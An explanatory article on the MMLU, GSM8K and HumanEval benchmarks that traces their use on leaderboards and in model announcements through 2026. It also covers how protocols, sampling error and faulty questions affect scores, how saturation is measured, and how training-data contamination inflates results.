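Large companies could write their own testing software, but most researchers used someone else's. EleutherAI's Language Model Evaluation Harness, a free package, let them run MMLU, GSM8K and many other tests on any open model with a single command. OpenAI already offered a program for running HumanEval, and in 2024 it released *simple-evals*, a small package of the tests it used for its own models. The package included MMLU, HumanEval and MGSM, a translated selection of GSM8K's problems, but not GSM8K itself.

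This software made the three tests easy to repeat, and Hugging Face used it to build a public ranking, the Open LLM Leaderboard, which opened in May 2023. New open models were appearing every few weeks at the time, and their developers were testing them in different ways. Anyone could submit a model to the leaderboard. Hugging Face ran every model through EleutherAI's harness with the same settings and ranked the models by their average score.

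| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The leaderboard opened with four tests: MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and TruthfulQA |
| November 2023 | Hugging Face added GSM8K and two other tests, WinoGrande and DROP, but soon removed DROP because of scoring problems |
| June 2024 | A second version replaced all six tests; MMLU-Pro took over from MMLU, and the hardest problems in MATH took over from GSM8K |
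| March 2025 | Hugging Face retired the leaderboard |

MMLU was on Hugging Face's leaderboard for 13 months and GSM8K for about seven. HumanEval was never on it, but Hugging Face also hosted a separate ranking for programming models that used HumanEval and translations of its problems into other programming languages.

Hugging Face gave several reasons for the change in June 2024. Models had reached human scores on some of the tests, including MMLU, and some newer models showed signs of having trained on questions like those in GSM8K. The leaderboard's software also wrongly stopped reading every model's GSM8K answer at a colon, so models that introduced their working with a phrase such as "Here is the calculation:" lost marks.

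In the second version, Hugging Face also rescaled each score before averaging so that random guessing counted as zero, much like the correction described earlier for MMLU. Without this, a test with four options adds more to a weak model's average than a test with ten.

### MMLU-Pro and MMMLU

MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU that a team led from the University of Waterloo in Canada published in June 2024. It has 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. The team gave MMLU's questions to eight small models and removed any question that more than four of them answered correctly. It then added new questions, mostly from a website of science problems. It also used GPT-4 to help write extra wrong options, so most questions have ten options instead of MMLU's four. A little over half of the final questions come from MMLU.

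MMLU-Pro also gives more weight to science, technology, engineering and mathematics, which make up nearly half of its questions, compared with about a third of MMLU's subjects. Law accounts for 9% of MMLU-Pro's questions and history for only 3%.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in May 2024, scored 88.7% on MMLU and 72.6% on MMLU-Pro. Fewer lucky guesses explain only roughly two of the 16 lost points. By the simple guessing formula, 88.7% on MMLU corresponds to knowing about 85% of the answers, and someone who knew 85% and guessed the rest from MMLU-Pro's ten options would still score about 86%. The rest of the drop must come from harder questions and from wrong options plausible enough to mislead the model.

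A chain of thought also helps much more on MMLU-Pro. It raised GPT-4o's score by about 19 points there, but by less than two on MMLU. This fits the team's aim of adding questions that test reasoning as well as knowledge. But *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) points out that the team never defined the "deliberate reasoning" its questions were meant to require, and infers from the team's analysis of GPT-4o's mistakes that it meant drawing logical conclusions.

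MMMLU (Multilingual MMLU) keeps the original questions and changes the language. OpenAI had used machine translation to test GPT-4 on MMLU in about two dozen languages. For MMMLU, released in September 2024, it hired professional translators to put the test set into 14 languages, including Spanish, Chinese, Swahili and Yoruba. Developers usually report the average over these languages. The questions still reflect their American sources, so a model taking the test in Swahili has to answer questions about American law and history. (MMMU, which has a very similar name, is a different test with college-level questions about images.)

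Anthropic's announcements show how quickly the new tests displaced the old ones. In June 2024, the results table for Claude 3.5 Sonnet still included MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval. The table for an improved version of the model, released that October, replaced MMLU with MMLU-Pro and omitted GSM8K, but kept HumanEval, with a score of 93.7%. The table for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 had none of the three, though it included MMMLU.

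OpenAI left GSM8K out of its main comparison for GPT-4o in May 2024 and used MGSM instead. But it still listed the original MMLU in April 2025, when it reported 90.2% for GPT-4.1.

### What developers highlighted in 2025

The most systematic record of these choices comes from Baack and colleagues, who reviewed the announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025. The developers were Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Mistral, the Allen Institute for AI and four Chinese companies (Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Z.ai). They recorded each benchmark that an announcement named and gave a score for, which is close to what "headline measure" means here. They found 231 benchmarks, and 27 of the 139 releases highlighted none.

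To rank the benchmarks, the team multiplied the number of developers that highlighted each one by the number of releases that highlighted it, then took the square root. A benchmark that nine developers highlighted in 25 releases would score 15, while one that a single developer highlighted in 49 releases would score 7. This prevents a company that releases dozens of models from deciding the ranking by itself.

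The team also ranked benchmarks separately for 35 closed models, 94 open-weight models and 10 fully open-source models. The public can download an open-weight model's parameters, and developers of fully open-source models generally publish the training data and code too.

| Benchmark | All models | Closed | Open-weight | Fully open-source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 1st | 3rd | 3rd | 5th |
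| GPQA Diamond | 2nd | 1st | 4th | – |
| MMLU-Pro | 4th | 16th | 2nd | joint 12th |
| MMLU | 10th | 35th | 6th | 1st |
| MMMLU | joint 11th | 8th | 19th | – |

In 2025, MMLU was still a headline measure for open models, but no longer for closed ones, where 34 other benchmarks ranked higher. It ranked first among fully open-source models, although that group had only ten releases, so a few announcements could change its position.

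Closed developers had mostly stopped advertising their models' scores on MMLU in English, but they still advertised scores on the same questions in other languages. MMMLU, which consists of MMLU's test questions in translation, ranked 8th for closed models. Chinese developers showed almost the reverse pattern, with MMLU ranked 8th, MMLU-Pro 2nd and MMMLU only 45th.

GSM8K and HumanEval were both among the 231 benchmarks, so at least one announcement highlighted each of them, but neither was still a common headline measure or made the overall top 15. The benchmark in 15th place, a university-run mathematics competition for high-school students called HMMT, appeared in 16.0% of the announcements. Developers still used HumanEval's problems slightly more than its rank suggests, because the team separately counted HumanEval+, a version with many more tests for each problem.

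The mathematics and programming tests that replaced them are closer to human exams than the originals. AIME 2025 is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination that strong high-school students sat in February 2025, and developers give models the whole paper. LiveCodeBench, which ranked 3rd overall, takes its problems from programming contests. SWE-bench Verified, which uses real problem reports, ranked 7th.

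GPQA Diamond, the most popular test for closed models, has multiple-choice questions that experts wrote to be hard for non-experts even with a search engine, and 90% of them are about chemistry or physics. Baack and colleagues note that its makers intended it for research on how people can check answers they could not have worked out themselves. Developers instead use it as a general measure of ability, roughly as they had used MMLU.

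No benchmark in 2025 had the position that the original three held in 2023. Of the 231 benchmarks that developers highlighted, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one company's announcements, and 89 appeared in only one release. Even AIME 2025 appeared in only 46.8% of announcements. If developers had chosen benchmarks independently, two announcements would both have included it only about 22% of the time. A table from early 2024 might have mixed different protocols, but readers could at least expect the next company's table to include the same tests.

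Developers also disagreed about what their tests measured. LiveCodeBench's makers call it a coding test, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it did the same. Others listed it under reasoning or under abilities needed by AI agents. Baack and colleagues conclude that developers use benchmarks largely to tell a story of progress, and less as standard measuring tools. The inconsistent labels are good evidence for this. The large number of benchmarks is weaker evidence, because some of the variety reflects the fact that models could do many more kinds of task in 2025 than in 2021.

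### Technical reports and base models

Baack and colleagues studied developers' announcements. They deliberately left out model cards, which describe a model's abilities and risks in more detail, and did not cover research papers. The older tests are easier to find in model cards and papers, especially in tables for base models.

DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report on its V3 model, for example, lists all three tests in its table for the base model, with scores of 87.1% on MMLU, 89.3% on GSM8K and 65.2% on HumanEval. The table for the finished chat model includes MMLU but omits GSM8K, and replaces HumanEval with a version in several programming languages.

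Chinese developers continued this practice in 2025. Alibaba reported that its largest Qwen3 base model scored 87.8% on MMLU and 94.4% on GSM8K. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 base model scored 87.8% and 92.1%. Both companies replaced the plain HumanEval score with EvalPlus, which combines HumanEval with another set of short Python problems and runs more tests on each program. Moonshot AI was not one of the 11 developers in the study of 2025 announcements, so its tables would not have been included in any case.

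For *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues read 61 model cards, technical reports and similar documents that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025, and found 190 benchmarks in them. From these and other sources, they chose 60 benchmarks for closer study, including MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval.

Their list also includes eight tests that grew out of the original three. Five are versions of MMLU: MMLU-Pro, MMMLU, a corrected selection called MMLU-Redux, a version in Indian languages and another multilingual version called Global-MMLU. Two are translations of GSM8K, and the last, MultiPL-E, translates HumanEval's problems into other programming languages. Together with the original three, they make up 11 of the 60 benchmarks. That share is probably higher than in the developers' documents themselves, because the team looked for extra multilingual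 tests to balance its sample.

Akhtar and colleagues also tested whether benchmarks saturate faster when developers use them more. They found almost no relationship between how often a benchmark appeared in technical reports and how saturated it was (a correlation of 0.05). Frequent reporting alone therefore doesn't explain why the best models' scores bunch together on some tests and not on others.

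### Late 2026

Anthropic's launches in 2026 show which results a closed developer now wants people to notice. When the company released Claude Fable 5 in June, The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains* reported its score of 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, which tests models on real software engineering tasks from public GitHub projects. Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.8 scored 69.2%, and OpenAI's GPT 5.5 scored 58.6%. Differences that large make a good headline, whereas only three points separated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 on HumanEval in the summer of 2024.

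The opening of Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), published in November, describes finished work and gives no test scores. The models had designed three working electronic devices, solved two open problems in black hole physics, and spent 30 hours putting the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. Vonk (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 is out*, reports that Anthropic's developer account did post a table of fourteen benchmarks on X during the launch, thirty seconds after a post about the model's speed and price.

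MGSM, a translation of 250 GSM8K problems into ten other languages, is also falling out of use. It had replaced GSM8K in some of the announcements of 2024. Vals AI, a company that tests models independently of their developers, has since archived it, noting that scores were so high that the test might soon be unable to distinguish between models.

People still publish scores on GSM8K itself, mostly outside major model launches. LLM Reference's *GSM8K* page, which collects scores from other sources, ranks 86 models with scores from 13.0% to 96.7%. One entry, dated 20 November 2026, is for a 27-billion-parameter model tested by the company PrismML. The page is a poor guide to which model is best because it doesn't show who tested the top-ranked model or with what software, and that model's 96.7% is slightly below the 96.8% that Meta had reported for Llama 3.1 more than two years earlier.

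## How exact are the scores, and can they still separate the best models?

Benchmark scores are less exact than they look. Testing the same model in a different way can change its score by several percentage points, a different set of similar questions would give a slightly different score, and some of the official answers are wrong. These errors mattered little in 2021, when Gopher beat GPT-3 on MMLU by 16 points. The best models now score so close together that the errors can determine which one ranks first, and HumanEval, the smallest of the three tests, can hardly separate them.

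### One model, several scores

In 2023, soon after Hugging Face opened its leaderboard, users noticed that Meta's LLaMA models had much lower MMLU scores there than in Meta's own paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the gap to the testing software. The leaderboard relied on EleutherAI's harness, while Meta had adapted the program that MMLU's makers released with the test. Hugging Face ran eight models through both programs, and also through HELM, a testing package from Stanford University. All three gave the models the same questions with five solved examples, but they read the answers differently:

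- The original program compares the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D and takes the highest.
- HELM takes the most likely next piece of text, whatever it is. If that is a word such as "Zygote", the model gets no mark, even if it rated the correct letter above the other three.
- The harness compared the probabilities of four complete answers, each made up of a letter and the text of the option.

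| Model | Original program | HELM | Harness (early 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA (65 billion parameters) | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA (30 billion) | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon (40 billion) | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

The harness ranked Falcon above both LLaMA models, while the other two programs ranked it below them. The probability of a complete answer depends partly on its length and on how natural its wording is, so the harness measured more than knowledge. GPT-NeoX did little better than guessing when choosing a letter, but it scored 33.3% on complete answers. Perhaps it gave plausible answers higher probability but had not learned to match letters to options. Volunteers soon rewrote the harness to work like the original program, and Hugging Face began retesting all its models.

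Scores can also differ by several points when testers use similar methods. Mai and Liang (2024), in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, gave 25 models the same five examples per subject and, as far as possible, identical prompts. The resulting scores ranged from 5.0 points below the developers' own figures to 1.8 points above them. All eight closed models scored lower than their developers had reported, by 3.1 points on average, while the 17 open models scored 0.5 points higher on average.

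Closed developers may have picked prompts that raised their scores, but the differences could have other causes. Anthropic's software rejected the standard prompt for Claude 2 models, so Mai and Liang had to change it. Claude 3 models tended to reply in full sentences until the prompt told them to answer with a single letter. OpenAI and Google had tested private versions of GPT-4 and PaLM 2 that outsiders could not use, whereas outsiders can test the same version of an open model that its developer tested.

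The differences changed some rankings. According to their developers, Claude 2.1 scored 78.5% and Mixtral 8x22B, an open model from the French company Mistral, scored 77.6%. When Mai and Liang tested them, Claude 2.1 scored 73.5% and Mixtral 77.8%.

Google used a more elaborate protocol to get Gemini Ultra's 90.0%, the score it announced as better than human experts. The model wrote 32 chains of thought for each question. If enough of them agreed on an answer, that answer counted. If not, the testers fell back on the answer that the model gave when it always chose the most likely next piece of text. Google set the required level of agreement separately for each model, using MMLU's validation questions. Its technical report, *Gemini* (2023), also gives scores for simpler methods:

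| How the model answered | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Five solved examples | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| Single answer, most likely text at each step | 84.0% | 84.2% |
| Vote among 32 chains of thought | 85.0% | 87.3% |
| Vote among 32, with the fallback | 90.0% | 87.3% |

Gemini Ultra is ahead only in the last row. GPT-4 led by 2.7 points with the usual five examples, and Gemini Ultra led by the same amount with Google's protocol. Google's announcement compared 90.0% from the last row with 86.4% from the first, and Mai and Liang point out that this was not a controlled comparison. Voting alone added only one point to Gemini Ultra's score, so most of the gain came from the rule for when to ignore the vote. The 90.0% may be a fair measure of what the model could do with 32 attempts and a tuned rule for choosing among them, but someone who asks it a question once gets a single attempt without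 that rule.

Reordering the answer choices can change how models rank on MMLU. Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024), in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, randomly shuffled the choices in part of MMLU and tested 11 models. Five of them changed rank, one by five places. Kendall's tau between the old and new rankings was 0.564, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. This means that about 12 of the 55 pairs of models changed order.

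Moving the correct answer from B to D doesn't change the knowledge a virology question requires, so some of the changes in the rankings must come from a bias toward certain letters or positions. Some may also be due to chance, since closely matched models can swap places after a tiny change in score. Replacing the letters with other symbols also caused major changes in the rankings.

### How much is luck?

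Even with a fixed protocol, a benchmark contains only a few of the questions that its makers could have asked. OpenAI's engineers could have written another 164 problems of the same difficulty, and a model would have scored slightly differently on them. The standard error estimates the typical size of this difference:

standard error = √(score × (1 − score) / number of questions)

If testers give two models separate sets of questions, luck affects both scores, so the standard error of the gap is about 1.4 times that of either score alone. Statisticians usually want a gap of at least 1.96 times the larger standard error, which two equally good models would exceed only about 5% of the time.

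| Test | Questions | Standard error at 90% | Gap needed between two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 164 | 2.3 points | 6.5 points |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 0.8 points | 2.3 points |
| MMLU | 14,079 | 0.25 points | 0.7 points |
| One MMLU subject | 100 | 3.0 points | 8.3 points |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, led Llama 3.1 on HumanEval by 92.0% to 89.0%, a difference of five problems and less than half the gap needed to tell them apart. Llama led on GSM8K by 96.8% to 96.4%, again about five problems, and on MMLU they were 0.1 percentage points apart. The developers used different protocols, but even with identical ones, none of the three tests could have shown which model was better by this standard.

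The figures in the table cover only chance variation in which questions the test includes. MMLU has so many questions that this variation is small, but a longer test doesn't reduce the differences caused by protocol. Mai and Liang's largest difference, 5.0 points, is seven times the 0.7 points in the table. The formula also treats the questions as a random sample from a larger collection. It is hard to say what that collection would be for MMLU, because students gathered whatever questions they could find free online.

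Developers normally give every model the same questions, which allows a more precise comparison. Testers can compare two models question by question. If the test happens to contain many questions that are hard for almost any model, both scores fall, and much of the effect cancels out in the comparison. Only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong help to show which is better.

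Suppose one model solves 1,200 of GSM8K's problems and another solves 1,180. They are 1.5 points apart, less than the 2.3 points needed. But if there are 99 problems that neither model solved, then the first solved 40 that the second missed, and the second solved 20 that the first missed. If the models were equally good, each of these 60 disagreements would be like a coin toss. A split at least as uneven as 40 to 20 would then happen only a little over 1% of the time, so this result is good evidence that the first model is better.

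The advantage depends on the models failing on the same problems. If their failures overlapped only by chance, both models would have failed about 13 problems, and the problems that only one model solved would have split 126 to 106. Luck alone would produce a split that uneven about one time in five.

This comparison requires each model's answer to each question, but developers' tables give only the totals. Mai and Liang published every prompt and answer for their 25 models, so anyone can compare those models this way.

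Even this method fails when scores are very close to the top. Five coin tosses all land the same way about 6% of the time, and six do so about 3% of the time. To meet the usual 5% standard, a model therefore has to win at least six disagreements, even if it loses none. If a model solves 159 of HumanEval's 164 problems (97.0%), a rival can win at most five, so even a rival with a perfect score could not be shown to be better.

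### Faulty questions

Some errors in the scores come from the tests themselves. In MMLU and GSM8K, the best models lose marks because some official answers are wrong and some questions are unclear. HumanEval's tests accept some wrong programs, which makes its scores too high.

Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) rechecked 5,700 MMLU questions by hand, 100 from each subject, for *Are We Done with MMLU?*. They estimated that 6.49% of MMLU's questions contain an error, and they found errors in 57% of the Virology questions they checked. Some of the faulty questions had a wrong official answer, while others were unclear, had several correct options or had none. MMLU-Redux consists of the rechecked questions with their errors labelled.

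If 6.5% of the official answers were wrong, a model that always gave the true answer would score 93.5%. The real limit is higher, because some flawed questions still have a sensible official answer. A model can also score on flawed questions by making the same mistake as the examiner, or by having seen the official answers during training.

Wrong official answers can put a worse model first. For example, a test might have 1,000 questions, 65 of them with wrong official answers. A strong model answers 99% of the 935 sound questions correctly and gives the true answer to all 65 faulty ones, which are marked wrong, so it scores 926, or 92.6%. A weaker model answers 97% of the sound questions correctly, which is 907. If it also gives the same wrong answer as the official one on 32 of the faulty questions, it scores 939, or 93.9%.

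Joshua Vendrow and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology cleaned up GSM8K's test problems in 2025. They inspected every problem on which at least one of several leading models disagreed with the official answer, then removed 110 problems, many of them ambiguous, and corrected the answers to 10 others. The result, GSM8K-Platinum, has 1,209 problems. This method can't catch a mistake in the official answer that all the models repeat, but it made a large difference.

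Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each made 45 mistakes on the original GSM8K and scored 96.6%. On the shorter GSM8K-Platinum, Llama made 17 mistakes and Claude made two. Most of both models' original "mistakes" came from bad problems, which hid a real difference between them. The new gap is only 1.2 points, but standard errors shrink as scores approach 100%, and 0.7 points would have been enough to separate these two models.

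HumanEval usually has fewer than ten tests per problem, so it misses many mistakes. In one problem, the function must return the elements that two lists have in common, sorted and without repeats. ChatGPT wrote a program that sorted the elements and then converted them into a Python set, which does not keep its contents in order. The program passed because the order happened to come out right on HumanEval's few short examples.

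*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* introduced EvalPlus, a tool that generates more tests for HumanEval. ChatGPT wrote about 30 inputs for each problem. A program then made small random changes to them, such as adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list, to produce about 1,000 more. For 83 of the problems, rules excluded inputs that the function was never meant to handle. A model's program passed if it gave the same outputs as a reference solution. The expanded benchmark, HumanEval+, has an average of 764 tests per problem.

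The team ran 26 models on both versions. Relative to the original scores, pass@1 fell by up to 19.3%, pass@10 by up to 24.9% and pass@100 by up to 28.9%. The falls in percentage points were smaller. GPT-4 had the largest, dropping 12.2 points from 88.4% to 76.2%. Twenty of its programs passed the original tests but failed the new ones.

The choice of tests mattered more than the number. GPT-4 scored 78.0% on a reduced version with 16 tests per problem, almost as low as its score on the full version. The most useful tests were those that had caught other models' wrong programs.

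*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* also reports that the new tests corrected a ranking. Two open models, WizardCoder-CodeLlama and Phind-CodeLlama, had done no better than ChatGPT on HumanEval but beat it on HumanEval+:

| Model | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | HumanEval (sampled) | HumanEval+ (sampled) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 73.2% | 63.4% | 69.4% | 62.5% |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama | 73.2% | 64.6% | 61.6% | 54.5% |
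| Phind-CodeLlama | 71.3% | 67.1% | 71.6% | 67.0% |

In the first two columns, each model wrote one program per problem, always choosing the most likely next piece of text. The last two columns estimate pass@1 from 200 programs per problem, generated with some randomness. WizardCoder leads ChatGPT by two problems on HumanEval+ but trails it by eight points in the sampled results. Phind-CodeLlama was already ahead of ChatGPT in the sampled results before the team added tests. Almost every model's score fell with the added tests, which is strong evidence that HumanEval overstates scores, but there is only weak evidence that it ranked these models wrongly.

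The same team found defects in 18 of HumanEval's 164 reference solutions. Ten had faulty logic, five failed on unusual inputs such as empty lists, and three were too slow. One solution, which checks whether a date is valid, was meant to reject the 31st of April, June, September and November, but a missing pair of brackets made it reject the 31st of every month.

These defects affect HumanEval scores less than they might seem to, because HumanEval doesn't mark programs against the reference solutions. None of the original tests caught the mistake in the date function, so a correct program could still pass. EvalPlus does use the reference solutions to get the correct outputs, so its team first rewrote and tested all of them.

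### Measuring saturation

People use the word "saturation" in different ways. When Hugging Face replaced its leaderboard's tests in 2024, it used the word in *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* to mean that models had reached human scores. Akhtar and colleagues reject human scores as a standard, partly because good ones are often unavailable and partly because a test may still separate models that have all passed the human score. They mainly ask whether testers can still tell the top models apart.

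They measure this with an index that compares the gap between the best and fifth-best models with its standard error:

R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the gap

saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index is 1 when the top five models are tied, and close to 0 when the gap between their scores is much larger than its standard error. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were saturated.

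That count depends heavily on how they calculated the standard error. Instead of the number of questions, they used its square root. Their own example is MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH. OpenAI's o3 had the best score, 99.2%, and Claude Opus 4 was fifth with 98.2%. The square root of 500 is about 22.4, so the calculation treats the test as if it had about 22 problems:

| | Using the square root (22.4) | Using all 500 problems |
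|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the gap | 3.38 points | 0.72 points |
| R | 0.30 | 1.40 |
| Saturation index | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| Category | Very high | Low |

The same calculation lowers the index for LiveCodeBench from 0.77 to almost zero, but for LiveBench, a regularly updated collection of tasks, only from 0.99 to 0.70. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number of questions, only 11 of the study's 60 benchmarks (18.3%) stayed in the same category. The order of the benchmarks changed much less, with a correlation of 0.92 between the two rankings. The index is therefore more useful for comparing benchmarks than for counting how many are saturated.

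The category names can also mislead. With all 500 problems, the gap between the first and fifth models on MATH-500 is 1.40 standard errors, below the usual threshold of 1.96, so the two are statistically indistinguishable under either version of the formula. A gap of exactly 1.96 standard errors would give an index of about 0.02, but "low" saturation runs from 0.01 to 0.3, so most of that range covers benchmarks whose first and fifth models can't be told apart.

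The formula also affects one of the study's main findings, that benchmarks with more questions tend to be less saturated. The number of questions is part of the formula, so a longer test gets a lower index even when the scores are the same. Suppose that the best model scores 95% and the fifth-best 93% on each of the three tests:

| Test | Index using the square root | Index using all questions |
|---|---|---|
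| HumanEval | 0.96 (very high) | 0.56 (moderate) |
| GSM8K | 0.88 (high) | 0.009 (very low) |
| MMLU | 0.66 (moderate) | practically 0 (very low) |

Longer tests can detect smaller differences, so it makes sense for an index of this kind to favour them. But because the index is calculated using the number of questions, part of the reported link would appear regardless of how benchmarks age. Calculating the index without the number of questions, which the team tried as another check on its categories, would be a better way to find out how much of the link remains.

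Akhtar and colleagues chose the square root because their benchmarks ranged from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and the largest would otherwise have had tiny standard errors. That would have been unrealistic, because the scores came from public leaderboards that often run tests in different ways. For a score of 90% on MMLU, the square root gives a standard error of 2.8 points instead of 0.25. The larger figure is about the same as the typical difference that Mai and Liang found for closed models. The correction has some merit, but it is crude because there is no reason for the effect of a different prompt to depend on the square root of the number of questions.

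The link with age is easier to accept because age is not part of the formula. Older benchmarks were more saturated, even after the team adjusted for citation counts. Multiple-choice tests were no more saturated than tests with open answers, so MMLU's format puts it at no clear disadvantage to GSM8K and HumanEval. The study also found no benefit from keeping test questions private, but only four of its 60 benchmarks had private questions, too few to show much.

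Of the three tests, HumanEval is the most clearly saturated. Akhtar and colleagues name it as a widely used test that saturated rapidly, and its small size leaves little doubt. GSM8K can separate very good models with its bad problems removed, as the results for Llama and Claude show, but a result of two mistakes in 1,209 problems leaves almost no room for a better model. MMLU has enough questions to detect small differences, but the differences between the best models are smaller than the effects of the protocol and the faulty questions. A one-point lead therefore means little unless the same people tested both models in the same way.

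### Is the whole format exhausted?

Test makers have usually responded to saturation by writing harder questions. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (May 2026) argues that this is no longer enough. It describes a common type of reasoning test, with text-only tasks that human experts can do within several hours and answers that are easy to mark. Its main example is GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that stayed useful for unusually long but is now "clearly saturated". MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval are tests of the same type, but their tasks are much easier, and most take a suitably skilled person minutes.

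Epoch AI advises benchmark designers to give up at least one of four features: text only, short tasks, easy marking, and tasks that human experts do better than AI. Its staff tried a task that wasn't text only at a team gathering. They laid out and labelled the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, then asked models to find the step in the manual that first used each part. The best models got about 40%, while people could apparently do the task in well under half an hour.

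For longer tasks, the essay suggests a series of card games in which a model must learn from one game to the next. For answers that are hard to mark, it suggests using people who already judge such work. The official judges of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, for example, marked AI solutions by the same criteria as the contestants'. The last option is to set problems no human has solved, as Epoch AI has done with a collection of open mathematics problems whose solutions a program can check. All of these take more time and money than writing another set of exam questions.

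The essay argues from examples, and one exam-style test, Humanity's Last Exam, only partly fits its argument. The test consists mostly of text questions with easily marked answers, but its saturation index was only 0.22. Akhtar and colleagues found a gap of 11.4 points between the best and fifth-best models, far more than chance would explain on a test with 2,500 questions.

A few of the old questions are still hard. Epoch AI reports that GPT-5.5 Pro, a leading model of spring 2026, still regularly got one GSM8K problem wrong. The problem is something of a trick question, probably by accident, and people get it wrong too.

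## Have the models seen the questions before?

Many models have seen some of the questions, because MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval are public and copies of their questions turn up in the text that developers use for training. This contamination can greatly raise a weak model's score. It explains much less of the best models' scores, at least in school arithmetic. Researchers have checked that subject most carefully, and the best models do nearly as well on new problems of the same kind.

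*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several ways test questions can get into training data. A program that collects web pages may pick up the test files themselves, or blog posts and teaching materials that discuss the questions. Collections of questions and answers for fine-tuning may include similar items. Some developers add test questions on purpose to get a better score.

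### Four ways to get a question right

In the earlier problem, a baker fills 6 trays with 8 rolls each and ends the day with 9 rolls. A model might answer correctly because it has memorized the problem and its answer. It might have trained on a paraphrase, in which a cook loads six trays with eight buns each, or on thousands of other problems in which people make things, sell some and count the rest. Or it might have learned to read and calculate from many kinds of text, and so be able to solve a problem unlike any it has seen.

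| What the model trained on | Does a search for matching text find it? | Does the score hold up on new questions? |
|---|---|---|
| The test questions | Usually | No |
| Paraphrases or translations of them | Seldom | No |
| Other questions in the same style | No | Yes, if the new questions are in that style too |
| Broad material that teaches the skill | No | Yes |

Practice on similar questions is not contamination, but it can make a model look better than it would on arithmetic in any other form.

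### Searching the training data

Developers usually check for contamination by searching their training data for runs of text that also occur in a test. OpenAI looked for 13 matching words in a row for GPT-3 and 50 matching characters for GPT-4, according to Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*. OpenAI reported that 25% of HumanEval was in GPT-4's training data. Meta found that more than 10% of MMLU's test questions were highly contaminated for Llama 2.

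*Infini-gram mini* (2025) reports a search of large web collections that found 27.7% of MMLU's questions in DCLM-baseline, a training collection with text up to 2022. This overlap is unsurprising because students had copied MMLU's questions from free websites. GSM8K was almost absent from the same collection, but 5.5% of it appeared in a web crawl from January 2025. Relatively little of HumanEval appeared in these general collections, but Yang and colleagues found 8% to 18% of it in code collections such as StarCoder-Data.

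These searches can produce false matches. Two different algebra questions in MMLU both offer the options "True, True", "False, False", "True, False" and "False, True", which is enough for a match. The searches also miss paraphrases. In one GSM8K problem, Janet's ducks "lay 16 eggs per day", and a search for ten matching words misses a version in which the ducks "produce 16 eggs each day".

Yang and colleagues therefore added a second stage. Their program finds the training texts closest in meaning to each test question, then uses GPT-4 to check whether any of them is a rewording. The program found rewordings of 12.8% of HumanEval in CodeAlpaca, a dataset generated by GPT-3.5. So a developer can accidentally contaminate a model by training it on text that another model wrote.

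Some developers now combine several kinds of check. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026), for example, compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items, including GSM8K problems, and looks for exact matches, near-copies and similar meanings. Outsiders can rarely do this, because most developers don't publish their training data.

### What paraphrases can do to a score

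Yang and colleagues also measured how much training on paraphrases alone could raise a model's scores. They had a language model reword every question in the three tests, rejected any version that a text search would catch, and trained 13-billion-parameter models on the rest.

| Test | Model | Before | Trained on paraphrases | Trained on the test itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Llama 2 | 54.8% | 85.9% | 100% |
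| GSM8K | Llama 2 | 28.7% | 95.3% | 100% |
| HumanEval | CodeLlama | 36.0% | 81.1% | 100% |

These scores are about as good as GPT-4's, although the models were far weaker. Training on translated versions of the tests also raised scores. Llama 2 scored 80.9% on MMLU after training on a Chinese version, while CodeLlama gained less from solutions in the programming language C, reaching 48.2% on HumanEval.

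This experiment shows how large the effect of contamination could be, but not how large it usually is. The Llama models were trained on only the reworded MMLU questions, and saw them 16 times. A paraphrase that occurs once among trillions of words of training text would presumably have a much smaller effect.

### Models that write out the test

If the training data are secret, testers can look for signs of memorization in the model's output. One method hides an option in a multiple-choice question and asks the model to fill it in. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) applied it to Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. All three models guessed the hidden option much less often in newly generated questions than in older tests, including the machine-learning part of MMLU-Pro. This suggests that even leading models have seen some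 of the older questions. But a model can sometimes work out a missing option from the pattern of the others, and according to the paper, this probably happened with some of its new questions.

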